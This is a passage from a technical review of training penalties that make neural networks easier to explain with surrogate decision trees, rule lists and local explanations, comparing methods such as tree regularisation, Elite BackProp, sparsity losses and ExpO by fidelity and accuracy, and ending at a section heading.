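Tree regularisation has only three results because Schaaf and colleagues could not get it to shorten the trees reliably on the other datasets. They blame the large number of settings in two networks that train together. It was also much slower:

| Training time (seconds) | L1-orthogonal | Tree regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2D parabola | 42.7 | 2,841.6 |
| Iris | 0.59 | 17.8 |
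| Breast cancer | 6.4 | 471.5 |

These times differ by a factor of roughly 30 to 70. Wu and colleagues write that tree regularisation takes less than twice as long as L2, but their example was a recurrent network on speech data that needed 2,116 seconds per epoch even with L2, so the extra work made less difference. Their smaller network for critical care needed 2.4 seconds per epoch with L2, while preparing the data for the estimator and retraining it took about 27 seconds. The relative slowdown therefore depends heavily on how often the estimator is retrained and how slow the main network is to begin with.

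Burkart, Huber and Faller apply the idea to rules. They train a rule-based surrogate alongside the network and penalise the network according to how hard the rules are to understand. Burkart and Faller later use a differentiable penalty, which avoids repeatedly rebuilding the surrogate during training.

### High fidelity from a simpler network

A stronger penalty brings fidelity close to 100%, but partly because it leaves the network with less behaviour to describe. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights at each of three penalty strengths, and extracted a tree from each network. Each cell of the table lists their results for L1-orthogonal regularisation from the weakest penalty to the strongest. Consistency is the share of test examples to which all ten trees give the same label.

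| Dataset | Average path length | Fidelity (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 7.9, 4.7, 2.4 | 91, 93, 98 | 100, 100, 70 |
| Mushroom | 14, 6.4, 1.4 | 98, 99, 100 | 100, 93, 90 |
| Adult income | 39, 16, 1.7 | 95, 98, 100 | 92, 88, 82 |
| Diabetes | 57, 16, 3.9 | 96, 98, 100 | 87, 59, 84 |

Under the strongest penalty, the trees for Mushroom and Adult income used fewer than two tests on average and matched their networks on almost every example. With the Frobenius norm, the trees for Titanic were similar, averaging 1.7 tests with a fidelity of 99%.

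One Mushroom tree predicts whether a mushroom is poisonous by checking only whether it has no odour. Schaaf and colleagues consider this tree too simple to tell us much about the network, and prefer another with an average path length of 6.1, which shows how several features combine. But if a strong penalty has reduced the network to little more than a test for odour, the one-test tree describes it accurately, even though the network itself has become crude.

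A heavily regularised network might also give most inputs the same label, and a tree that always predicts that label would then have high fidelity. Schaaf and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so readers can't tell how much of the near-perfect fidelity is due to it.

### Different trees from each training run

Consistency was lower under the strongest penalty than under the weakest on all four datasets, although on Diabetes it was lowest under an intermediate penalty. The results with the Frobenius norm were less regular. Consistency on Mushroom fell from 100% to 53%, but on Titanic it fell from 94% to 70% and then rose to 100% under the strongest penalty.

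These figures are strict because an example counts as agreement only if all ten trees give the same answer. If each tree independently differed from a common answer on 2% of examples, all ten would give that answer on only 82% of examples.

Schaaf and colleagues explain the low consistency in two ways. Tree algorithms are unstable, and networks trained from different starting weights end up different. They suspect that their regulariser makes the second problem worse. This fits how L1 penalties work, because when two features carry nearly the same information, the penalty favours keeping one of them, and the starting weights may determine which. One network might then depend on a patient's number of earlier hospital stays and another on the number of medicines, and a faithful tree would describe each network correctly. In that case, the low consistency would come from the networks, and improving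 the tree algorithm would not remove it.

The experiment can't separate these two causes, because every tree came from a different network. Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), in *CGXplain*, list instability among the weaknesses of existing rule-extraction methods. These methods can produce different explanations for the same network because they use tree algorithms as an intermediate step. Their method uses linear programming instead and produces exactly the same rules each time.

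Wu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about tree regularisation, finding that a strong penalty made the trees more stable. They trained ten networks on synthetic data with 14 on/off features, seven of which were pure noise. With a strong penalty, seven of the ten trees had the same structure, which tested three features and recovered the rule behind the labels. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape.

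Wu and colleagues describe the other three trees under the strong penalty as similar, with the same tests plus some extra branches. That is true of two of them, though their extra tests use noise features. The last tree, as printed, starts with a noise feature, uses another further down, and shares only one test with the other nine. The task was also unusually favourable, because a short rule determined the labels. Real data may allow several equally good short rules, and a strong penalty can't make every run produce the same one. Wu and colleagues compared the trees' structure, while Schaaf and colleagues compared their labels.

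### Pictures, but no convolutional network

Only one published experiment appears to have tested either regulariser on images. In the 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues applied tree regularisation to fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks had 128 units in each hidden layer and took raw pixels as input. A tree over pixels would be unreadable, so Wu and colleagues divided each image into grids of boxes, first two by two, then four by four, eight by eight and so on, and gave the tree the average brightness of every box. A test in the tree might be whether the top left quarter of the image is dark.

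Without regularisation, the network was over 10 points more accurate than trees trained on the true labels. L1 and L2 penalties had little effect until they were so strong that the network's accuracy fell to chance. With tree regularisation, accuracy declined more gradually, and the networks were the most accurate at short to moderate path lengths, especially on Fashion-MNIST. Stronger penalties also produced trees that used fewer boxes, often on parts of a digit or garment, or on blank areas that help distinguish the classes.

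Wu and colleagues do not report fidelity for these trees, so the experiment shows that a fairly accurate image network can have a short tree, but not how well the tree describes the network. The boxes also depend on the digits and garments being centred and similar in size. Wu and colleagues call the experiment a first step and expect such boxes not to be good enough for ImageNet.

Schaaf and colleagues left convolutional networks to future work, and as of December 2026 neither regulariser seems to have been tested on one in published work. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's sparse oblique trees do not change the network, and the tree supervision loss for neural-backed trees does not simplify the tests on features.

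L1-orthogonal regularisation would need adapting for a convolutional network. In the first layer, the L1 penalty would push a filter with 75 weights towards using a single pixel, which would make it useless for detecting a pattern. Applying the penalty only to the fully connected layers, whose inputs are filter activations, would make more sense. A neuron with one large weight would then depend on one filter at one position, which a tree could test directly. This might bring the tree closer to the network, as L1-orthogonal regularisation did on the Diabetes data, or it might remove the combinations of filters that make the network accurate.

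## Regularisers that make convolutional filters sparse and class-specific

A training penalty can act on a network's activations instead of its weights. It then limits which images each filter responds to, without removing the weights the filter uses to detect a pattern. If each class activates a few filters strongly and the rest hardly at all, a tree that tests whether filters are on or off has fewer filters to choose from, and binarising the activations should discard less information. Researchers have trained VGG-16 with and without such a penalty and fitted a tree or a list of rules to each version. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether regularisation makes a tree match its convolutional network more closely.

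### Elite BackProp

In *Elite BackProp*, Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021) propose a penalty that ties each class to a small group of "elite" filters. The penalty suits the kind of on/off tree used in ERIC, which they also built. Unlike networks trained with the filter loss, theirs need no extra layers or masks.

The method first averages each filter's feature map to get one activation per filter and image. During training, it keeps a running total of every filter's activations on the images of each class. For each class, it ranks the filters by their totals and makes the top *K* the elites. The penalty is

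*R* = Σ Σ *v*(*j*, *c*ᵢ) · *A*ᵢⱼ

where the sums run over images *i* and filters *j*, *A*ᵢⱼ is the activation of filter *j* on image *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the image's class. The factor *v* is zero if the filter is an elite for that class. Otherwise it is the filter's total for the class divided by the total of the lowest-ranked elite. Training minimises the usual classification error plus λ*R*.

Suppose the class is "street", there are four filters, and *K* is 2. A new photograph of a street arrives:

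| Filter | Total on streets so far | Elite | Factor *v* | Activation on new image | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 50 | yes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Wall | 40 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic sign | 30 | no | 30 / 40 = 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Grass | 4 | no | 4 / 40 = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The penalty for this image is 1.6. It suppresses the sign filter's response to streets 7.5 times as strongly as the grass filter's, and does not affect the crowd and wall filters. The suppression is strongest for a filter that narrowly misses the elite. If the sign filter's total were 39, its factor would be 0.975, while the wall filter, with a total of 40, would still have no penalty. A slight early lead can therefore decide which filter stays active, and two training runs may end up with different elites. Kasioumis and colleagues do not report how much the elites varied between runs.

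One filter can be an elite for several classes. For example, trees grow beside forest roads, highways and streets, so one tree filter can serve all three classes. Kasioumis and colleagues want the network to reuse filters this way instead of learning a separate tree filter for each class.

The network can halve the penalty *R* without changing its predictions by halving every activation in the layer and doubling the weights that follow. Kasioumis and colleagues recommend an L2 penalty on the next layer's weights to prevent this. They left it out of their main experiments to keep the comparison with other methods fair, and it made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

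### Trees with and without the penalty

Kasioumis and colleagues took a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it to classify three kinds of road scene (forest road, highway and street) and, as a separate task, six kinds of animal from Pascal VOC. They applied the penalty to the top convolutional layer and trained the whole network for 100 epochs. They binarised the filters, counting a filter as on if its activation was more than one standard deviation above the mean, and fitted a pruned decision tree to the network's labels.

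They compared the penalty with ordinary training and with four other ways of making activations sparse:

- Sparseout extends dropout, which switches off random units during training, with a setting that controls how sparse the activations become.
- Duty Cycle keeps only the strongest activations in a layer, and gives a boost to units that have not been active recently.
- k-WTA (*k* winners take all) keeps the *k* strongest activations and sets the others to zero.
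- Expected-activation regularisation penalises units whose average activation departs from a fixed low level.

None of these four uses class labels to decide which filters should be active. The tables give averages over three runs. Sparsity is calculated with the Hoyer measure, which is 0 when activity is spread evenly and 1 when it is all in one place.

| Road scenes | Network accuracy (%) | Tree accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Filters in tree | Rules | Sparsity |
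|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.46 | 78.95 | 82.35 | 44 | 56 | 0.559 |
| Elite BackProp | 89.47 | 84.48 | 89.87 | 12 | 36 | 0.929 |
| Sparseout | 89.03 | 80.64 | 84.84 | 36 | 46 | 0.633 |
| Duty Cycle | 89.16 | 82.16 | 87.11 | 28 | 39 | 0.741 |
| k-WTA | 89.32 | 80.85 | 86.46 | 31 | 45 | 0.644 |
| Expected activation | 88.93 | 79.04 | 84.38 | 19 | 36 | 0.927 |

| Pascal animals | Network accuracy (%) | Tree accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Filters in tree | Rules | Sparsity |
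|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.49 | 57.18 | 57.68 | 54 | 63 | 0.454 |
| Elite BackProp | 89.20 | 71.48 | 72.69 | 26 | 32 | 0.861 |
| Sparseout | 92.20 | 66.98 | 68.26 | 39 | 51 | 0.488 |
| Duty Cycle | 87.53 | 53.45 | 67.33 | 44 | 58 | 0.619 |
| k-WTA | 91.92 | 70.41 | 71.19 | 48 | 53 | 0.483 |
| Expected activation | 87.92 | 58.12 | 59.25 | 42 | 41 | 0.731 |

On road scenes, Elite BackProp removed about two fifths of the disagreements between the tree and the network, and the tree needed only 12 filters instead of 44. This is notable because a smaller tree usually has lower fidelity. The network did not lose accuracy. On the animal images, fidelity rose by 15 points, but the tree still disagreed with the network on 27% of images, too many for a reader to rely on it to predict what the network will do.

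The 89.87% fidelity applies only to explanations of the network trained with Elite BackProp, while explanations of the ordinary network have a fidelity of 82.35%.

Two details make the result more credible. Kasioumis and colleagues chose each method's settings by the network's accuracy on separate images, with sparsity as the tie-breaker, rather than by fidelity. They also varied *K*, which is 25 in the tables, from 10 to 300. As *K* grew and the penalty exempted more filters, the trees used more filters, fidelity fell, and the results approached those of the other methods. This suggests that the gain comes from the penalty and not just from further training.

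However, three runs are few, and the tables do not show how much the runs varied. The Duty Cycle results for the animals also contain an error. The network's accuracy and the tree's fidelity imply that the tree is at least 54.86% accurate, but the printed figure is 53.45%.

### Why sparsity alone is not enough

Sparser networks did not always have higher fidelity. Expected-activation regularisation made the road network almost as sparse as Elite BackProp did (0.927 against 0.929), but its fidelity was only 2 points above that of ordinary training. The Duty Cycle network was much less sparse but had higher fidelity. On the animals, k-WTA made the network hardly sparser than ordinary training did, yet fidelity reached 71.19%. That is 1.5 points below Elite BackProp, or about 21 of the 1,399 test images, a gap that could be due to chance. Expected-activation regularisation made the animal network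 considerably sparser than k-WTA did, but its fidelity was 12 points lower.

A sparse filter helps a tree only if it is on more often for some classes than for others. Suppose two filters are each on for 10% of photographs. The first is on only for streets, so a test on it picks out a group containing only streets. The second is on equally often for all three kinds of road, so a test on it does not help to tell them apart. Elite BackProp favours the first kind of filter because it ranks filters separately for each class.

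This can't be the whole explanation, since k-WTA ignores the labels and did almost as well on the animals. The experiments don't show why. Elite BackProp's clearer advantage on that task is its smaller tree, which used 26 filters, compared with 48 for k-WTA.

The penalty may also make filters easier to name. Kasioumis and colleagues show a filter that responded to trees, roads and cyclists before training with the penalty, and only to trees afterwards. Another responded to traffic signs and trees before, and only to signs afterwards. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how many filters improved.

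### Ordered rules in place of a tree

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, tested Elite BackProp on more tasks, using an ordered list of rules instead of a tree. An algorithm called FOLD-SE-M learns the list from the on/off filters. It adds conditions to a rule until the rule covers many images of one class and few of any other. It then learns exceptions by treating the wrongly covered images as the ones to find. A finished list might begin like this:

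1. If the bed filter is on, the room is a bedroom.
2. Otherwise, if the bathtub filter is on and the sofa filter is off, it is a bathroom.

The first rule that applies determines the class, so the second rule covers only images without an active bed filter. Unlike the paths of a tree, the rules don't all have to begin with the same test.

Padalkar and colleagues trained VGG-16 on six sets of scenes and a set of 43 types of German traffic sign, then retrained each network for another 50 epochs with Elite BackProp. They ran the whole experiment five times. On average, the number of conditions in the rules fell from 120 to 36, while fidelity rose only from 78% to 80%. Fidelity rose on four tasks, fell slightly on two and stayed the same on one. The largest increase was on traffic signs, from 75% to 85%, but the standard deviation between runs there was 13 points. Without the signs, average fidelity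 would have risen by less than 1 point.

The gains of 7.5 and 15 points that Kasioumis and colleagues measured therefore did not carry over to these tasks. On two of them, rules from the ordinary network already had a fidelity of 93% or more, which left little room for improvement. But on a task with ten kinds of room, fidelity was only 46% without the penalty and 49% with it. Padalkar and colleagues learned the rules for that task from only the 10% of each class's images that the network classified most confidently, which may have lowered fidelity on harder images. The two studies also used different binarisation thresholds and rule learners, and either could explain why their results differ. The evidence that Elite BackProp makes explanations shorter is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more faithful.

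NeSyFOLD also names the filters automatically. It measures where each filter is active on photographs in which people have marked every object. The photographs show the same kinds of scene as the network's task, which avoids the mismatch that produced names like "toilet" for a coffee cup. Padalkar and colleagues then checked on test images whether a named object was visible in the filter's active area. Filters passed more often after Elite BackProp, and their names listed fewer objects. The check was lenient, because a filter named after several objects passed if any one of them was visible. It also covered only images that the rules had classified correctly.

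### Training filters to be on or off

Elite BackProp discourages the wrong filters from responding to a class, but an elite filter's activation can still fall close to the threshold, so binarisation can still lose information. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore train the filters' activations directly towards 0 and 1.

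Before the new loss takes effect, the method assigns *K* filters to each class and calculates a threshold for each filter from its activations on the training images:

θⱼ = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

Here the activation is the L2 norm of the feature map, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The method subtracts the threshold from this norm and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the same σ function that soft decision trees use:

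*s*ₙⱼ = σ(‖*f*ₙⱼ‖ − θⱼ)

The sparsity loss compares this number with a target *t*ₙⱼ, which is 1 if filter *j* belongs to the class of image *n* and 0 if it does not:

Loss = −(1 / *NF*) Σ Σ [*t*ₙⱼ log *s*ₙⱼ + (1 − *t*ₙⱼ) log(1 − *s*ₙⱼ)]

The sums run over *N* images and *F* filters. Training minimises the classification error plus five times this loss. Afterwards, rounding *s* to the nearest whole number gives the on/off values for the rules.

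For example, a filter assigned to bathrooms might have a threshold of 6. If its norm on a bathroom is 6.5, *s* is 0.62, which only just rounds to "on", and the filter adds 0.47 to the sum. At a norm of 9, *s* is 0.95 and it adds only 0.05. If the norm is 9 on a kitchen, where the target is 0, the filter adds 3.05. Training therefore moves each norm away from the threshold, in the direction the image's label requires.

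Padalkar and colleagues tried five versions of the method on the same seven tasks. The table gives the averages.

| Training | Rules' accuracy (%) | Conditions in rules | Network accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 78 | 36 | 90 | 80 |
| Loss added halfway through, most active filters | 77 | 30 | 90 | 79 |
| Loss from the start, most active filters | 86 | 24 | 89 | 87 |
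| Loss from the start, random filters | 87 | 17 | 90 | 87 |
| Random filters, no classification error | 79 | 14 | 26 | 24 |
| Random filters, no thresholds | 61 | 12 | 81 | 60 |

"Most active" means that each class received the filters that responded to it most strongly at the time of assignment. The version with random filters did best. Compared with Elite BackProp, its rules were 9 percentage points more accurate and had 53% fewer conditions, and their average accuracy was within 3 points of the network's. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that the filters that stand out after ordinary training may not be the best ones for the new loss. The version without thresholds failed because a norm is never negative, so *s* never falls below 0.5 and no filter can get close to "off".

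The comparison with Elite BackProp is not quite fair, because its results are the same as those in the NeSyFOLD paper, where the networks were trained at a tenth of the learning rate used here. A better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap. But the learning rate is unlikely to explain all of it, because the version that added the loss halfway through training used the higher rate and did no better than Elite BackProp.

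### Fidelity task by task

The two studies together report fidelity on the same tasks for networks trained with no penalty, with Elite BackProp and with the two best versions of the sparsity loss. All figures are percentages, and every explanation is an ordered list of rules.

| Task | No penalty | Elite BackProp | Sparsity loss, most active filters | Sparsity loss, random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
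| Bathroom, bedroom | 93 | 93 | 97 | 98 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 85 | 87 | 94 | 95 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94 | 92 | 96 | 97 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 83 | 82 | 91 | 89 |
| Five kinds of room | 67 | 70 | 78 | 75 |
| Ten kinds of room | 46 | 49 | 66 | 63 |
| 43 traffic signs | 75 | 85 | 90 | 95 |

Both versions of the sparsity loss improved on the unpenalised network in all seven tasks, by 2 to 20 points. The gains were larger on tasks with more room for improvement, and more consistent than those from Elite BackProp.

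The average gap of 3 points in accuracy understates the gap on the harder tasks. With random filters, the rules were about 1 point more accurate than the network on each of the four smallest tasks, which lowers the average. They were 10 points less accurate on five kinds of room and 8 points less accurate on ten. On ten kinds of room, the rules and the network still gave different labels to more than a third of images.

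As with Elite BackProp, the fidelity that Padalkar and colleagues report must describe the retrained network, not one trained without the sparsity loss, although they call it the "original CNN". When they left classification error out of the training loss, the rules were still 94% accurate on bathrooms and bedrooms. An ordinary network is about 97% accurate on that task, so the rules would have to agree with it on at least 91% of images, but the reported fidelity is 49%. That figure makes sense if the rules were compared with the network trained by the same strategy, whose fully connected layers had never learned the task and were guessing.

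### A layer that spells out the class

The sparsity loss sets each filter's target by the class label, which raises doubts about what the rules explain. Suppose there are three kinds of room with five filters each, and training succeeds perfectly. The five bathroom filters are then on for every bathroom and off for everything else, so a test on one of them only checks whether the network has recognised a bathroom. Two such tests, for different kinds of room, would reproduce all the labels, but they would not show how the network recognised the rooms, because that happens in the layers below. Neural-backed trees have the same limitation, since they only rearrange the network's class scores.

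The results are consistent with this worry. The rules for the three rooms had 7 conditions on average, and the rules for the 43 traffic signs had 43, or one per class. Stronger evidence comes from the network trained without a classification loss, which learned about the classes only through the filters' targets. Rules over its filters were still 79% accurate on average and 90% accurate on the signs, so the sparsity loss had evidently trained the filters to indicate the class.

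Assigning filters to classes at random makes the filters harder to interpret when there are many classes. In the traffic sign task, each of the 43 classes receives 20 of VGG-16's 512 filters, which makes 860 assignments. On average, about half the filters would be assigned to two or more classes. A filter might have to respond to both a stop sign and a particular speed limit, and there may be no single visual pattern to name it after.

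Padalkar and colleagues offer some evidence that the filters detect objects, not just classes. For each of the three room classes, they took the first filter that the rules required to be on and marked where it was active in the three images that activated it most. The bathroom filters responded to toilets and sinks, the bedroom filters to beds, and the kitchen filters to stoves and cabinets. This was also true of the network trained without a classification error. Unlike a class score alone, the rules can therefore show a reader which part of the image matters.

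But a filter trained to detect bathrooms would probably also respond most strongly to toilets, because they are the best evidence of a bathroom. The three images that activate the filter most are also the ones most likely to contain a typical object. Harder images would be more informative, such as bathrooms with the toilet and sink painted out, or a toilet in a shop window, but Padalkar and colleagues do not report testing any.

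Giving several filters the same target may also make the rules unstable. If all five bathroom filters are on for the same images, whether the rule includes the one that responds to toilets or the one that responds to sinks may depend on chance.

Elite BackProp also uses class labels, but this objection applies to it less because it never requires a filter to be on and it lets classes share elite filters. If its filters only identified the three kinds of road, a tree would need just two or three of them, but the trees used 12 filters and 36 rules. The method with the highest fidelity in these experiments may therefore have the rules that explain the least.

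One way around the problem is to use penalties that ignore the labels. *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) divides each layer's filters into groups and uses one penalty to encourage the filters in a group to be active in the same part of an image. A second penalty keeps each filter's activity close to a single point, and a third allows the weights of unneeded groups to shrink during training. In one experiment, a small network learned to detect squares in images of squares, circles and triangles in three colours. These images have 15 possible concepts (three shapes, three colours and nine combinations). With the penalties, the second layer's filters matched 14 of them, compared with 10 under ordinary weight decay. The label gave no information about most of these concepts, so rules based on such filters could not simply repeat the class.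 However, Varshneya and colleagues assessed the filters by how well they matched concepts, and did not fit trees to them.

### Class-specific gates

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides a test of whether a network depends on its class-specific filters. The method gives every pair of class and filter a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns. In some epochs, training multiplies each filter's activation by its gate for the image's true class. If a filter's gate for planes is 0, the network has to recognise planes without that filter. A penalty keeps the total of the gates low, so most filters end up serving one class or a few. The other epochs and the finished network use no gates.

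On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 trained this way was 91.9% accurate, against 91.7% with ordinary training. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters whose gates for planes were above 0.5, the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still recognised planes after they removed the 10% of its filters most active on planes. Its other filters could evidently make up for the loss.

When a tree tests a plane filter in the gated network, the test is more likely to reflect how the network reaches its prediction, because the network depends on the group that filter belongs to. In the ordinary network, the tree could test a filter that is active but unnecessary. However, the experiment did not include a surrogate tree. The gates, like the sparsity loss, also tie filters to whole classes rather than to parts such as wings.

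### Short rules from vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer, and they have no convolutional filters to use in rules. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replace the final classifier with a layer of 128 units and train it with three penalties. One makes the outputs similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. Another pushes each output towards 0 or 1, and the last keeps most outputs near 0. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules over these units.

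On the scene and traffic sign tasks, the rules averaged about 12 conditions and were just over 5% more accurate than an ordinary vision transformer. The rules themselves make the final decision, and Padalkar and Gupta do not report a fidelity score.

For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules reached 99% accuracy. The first gives "bedroom" if a unit named "bed" is on. If that unit is off, the second gives "bathroom" unless a unit named after a water cooler, a tray, a refrigerator and a range is on. The third gives "kitchen" if a unit named "refrigerator" is on. Only the bed unit clearly responded to the object in its name. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that the other two respond to a mixture of features and that their names can mislead. So a layer trained with class labels can support short, highly accurate rules even when most of the units in those rules have no clear meaning. The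 same could happen in a convolutional network, although its filters are usually easier to interpret.

Unlike the studies of Elite BackProp and the sparsity loss, *AtomEx* (2026) tests whether an explanation's decision changes with the network's when part of an image is deleted. It summarises vision transformers with scorecards, which add up points for features found in an image. On three tasks, the scorecards agreed with the networks on 98.6% to 99.6% of images, with each class given equal weight. But when a deletion changed the network's decision, the scorecard's decision rarely changed with it.

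## Penalising the mismatch between network and explanation during training

Penalties on a tree's size, or on a network's weights or activations, can improve agreement between the tree and the network only indirectly. A more direct method is to add the difference between the explanation's output and the network's to the training loss. Researchers have tried this mainly for explanations of single predictions and for saliency maps, and few of the experiments involve trees.

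### ExpO

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a popular way of explaining a single prediction. It samples points around the input, runs them through the network and fits a linear function to the outputs. Each weight in the function estimates how much the prediction would change if one feature rose by one unit. Where the network's output bends sharply, no linear function fits well, and the weights are unreliable. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, train networks to avoid such bends. Their method, ExpO (explanation-based optimization), has four steps for each training input *x*:

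1. Sample *m* points *x*′ⱼ at random around *x*.
2. Compute the network's output *f*(*x*′ⱼ) for each point.
3. Find the linear function β that fits these outputs with the smallest squared error.
4. Add the error that remains to the training loss.

The penalty is

*R*(*x*) = (1/*m*) Σ (*f*(*x*′ⱼ) − βᵀ*x*′ⱼ)²

Suppose there is one feature, the sampled points are −1, 0 and 1, and the network outputs 0, 0 and 3. The best-fitting straight line gives −0.5, 1 and 2.5, so the penalty is (0.25 + 1 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.5. Training reduces the penalty by moving the network's outputs closer to a line. The best β has an exact formula, so gradient descent can account for the fitting step, and ExpO doesn't need a second network like the one that estimates path length in tree regularisation.

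The number of points, *m*, has to be larger than the number of features, because otherwise the linear function can fit the outputs perfectly. The computation needed for the fit also grows with the cube of the number of features, which is about 3.4 quadrillion for the 150,528 pixel values that VGG-16 takes as input. Plumb and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation and varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

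They tested ExpO on fully connected networks for seven tabular regression tasks, with 20 runs each. The table omits one task that is almost linear. Local error is the average squared difference between the network and LIME's linear function near a test input. (Plumb and colleagues call it neighbourhood fidelity, but lower is better.)

| Task | Local error, ordinary | Local error, ExpO | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, ExpO |
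|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Communities | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Housing | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Music | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Red wine quality | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Song release year | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Local error fell by 28% to 92%, and prediction error changed little. Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties had no significant effect on local error, although an L1 penalty helped Schaaf and colleagues' trees on some datasets. Sparse weights can align a network's boundaries with a tree's tests, but they don't make the network's output linear. Plumb and colleagues also note that LIME has difficulty explaining small decision trees, whose output jumps at each threshold. So a network that suits one kind of explanation may not suit another.

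ExpO also changes the behaviour being explained. For one house, LIME's explanations of the ordinary network and the ExpO network had the same local error, 0.0033. The number of rooms had the largest weight (0.31) in the explanation of the ordinary network, where the share of lower-status residents had a weight of −0.24. In the explanation of the ExpO network, the share of lower-status residents had the largest weight (−0.47).

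The most convincing result comes from a user study. Participants had to raise the predicted price of a house to a target range by changing one feature at a time, using LIME's weights as a guide. They needed 8.0 changes on average with the ExpO network and 11.5 with the ordinary one. ExpO's loss doesn't include this task, so the result is better evidence that the explanations are useful than the lower local error is.

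Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper with the same title, also give a bound on how much larger the local error can be on new inputs than on the training inputs. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the network doesn't depend on the training inputs, but ExpO trains the network on them. The measured errors on test data are therefore more persuasive than the bound.

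### A stability test on a convolutional network

Plumb and colleagues tried a different penalty on a convolutional network for MNIST digits. A linear function of pixels means little, so they explained the network with saliency maps, which show how strongly the class score depends on each pixel. The penalty was the average of (*f*(*x*′ⱼ) − *f*(*x*))², where each neighbour *x*′ⱼ differs from the image *x* by at most 0.05 in any pixel. It discourages every change in the output, including changes that a linear function could explain.

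The stability score measures the squared difference between the saliency maps of neighbouring images, so a lower score means more stable maps. It fell from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99%. The maps also looked cleaner and followed the pen strokes.

This improvement may reflect the scale of the maps more than their content. The maps consist of gradients, and the penalty favours small gradients. If every gradient became 93 times smaller and the pattern stayed the same, the squared difference would fall by a factor of about 8,700, which would account for the whole gain. Plumb and colleagues don't mention rescaling the maps before comparing them. A stable map also isn't necessarily faithful, since a map that was identical for every image would be perfectly stable.

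### Training a network together with local trees

*Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses decision trees in place of linear functions. It describes training as a cooperative game between a network and a set of "witnesses", simple models that each describe the network in one neighbourhood.

The main experiment used Tox21, a collection of 7,831 molecules with labels for 12 kinds of toxicity. The model was a graph convolutional network, which processes atoms and the bonds between them instead of pixels. The trees tested whether a molecule contained particular chemical substructures. A molecule's neighbourhood consisted of the molecules most similar to it.

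Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the network fixed and fits a tree to its outputs in each neighbourhood. The second holds the trees fixed and updates the network to minimise

Σ [error(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + (λ/*m*ᵢ) Σ |*f*(*x*ⱼ) − *g*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ)|]

Here *g*ᵢ is the tree for molecule *i*, and the inner sum runs over the *m*ᵢ molecules in its neighbourhood. Suppose a neighbourhood has three molecules with network outputs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the tree has one test. It might put the first two in a leaf with the value 0.8 and the third in a leaf of its own. The penalty then pushes the network's first two outputs towards 0.8, unless the loss on the true labels outweighs it. The tree doesn't change during this step, so training doesn't need a gradient through it, and an ordinary greedy algorithm can build it.

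A tree with a leaf for every molecule could match any network, which would make the penalty useless. Lee and colleagues therefore limit the tree's depth according to the size of the neighbourhood. For a neighbourhood of 59 molecules, the limit is five levels, or 32 leaves. But about 40% of the molecules had neighbourhoods of two or fewer molecules, where a single test may be enough for the tree to match the network perfectly, so the penalty could do little there.

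The table compares ordinary training, this method, and a strict version of it that limits the average mismatch in every neighbourhood. Agreement is the share of pairs that the trees and the network rank in the same order.

| | Ordinary | Penalty | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's AUC for toxicity | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.744 |
| Local trees' AUC for toxicity | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Agreement within neighbourhoods | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.764 |
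| Agreement across test molecules | 0.922 | 0.967 | 0.959 |

The penalty improved agreement without making the network less accurate, but the gain within neighbourhoods was small. Cutting the trees by up to three levels reduced agreement across test molecules only from 0.967 to 0.958, which was still higher than the agreement between the deeper trees and the ordinary network.

Lee and colleagues trained a network with convolutional and recurrent layers to forecast vibrations in machine bearings, using linear witnesses. As they strengthened the penalty by increasing λ, the mismatch fell from 0.042 to 0.000, but the forecasting error rose from 0.081 to 0.098. By then the witnesses no longer changed over time, so the network had evidently become a single linear function. The explanation became accurate because the network became simple, as also happened with the most heavily regularised networks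 of Schaaf and colleagues.

### Heatmaps that move onto the tumour

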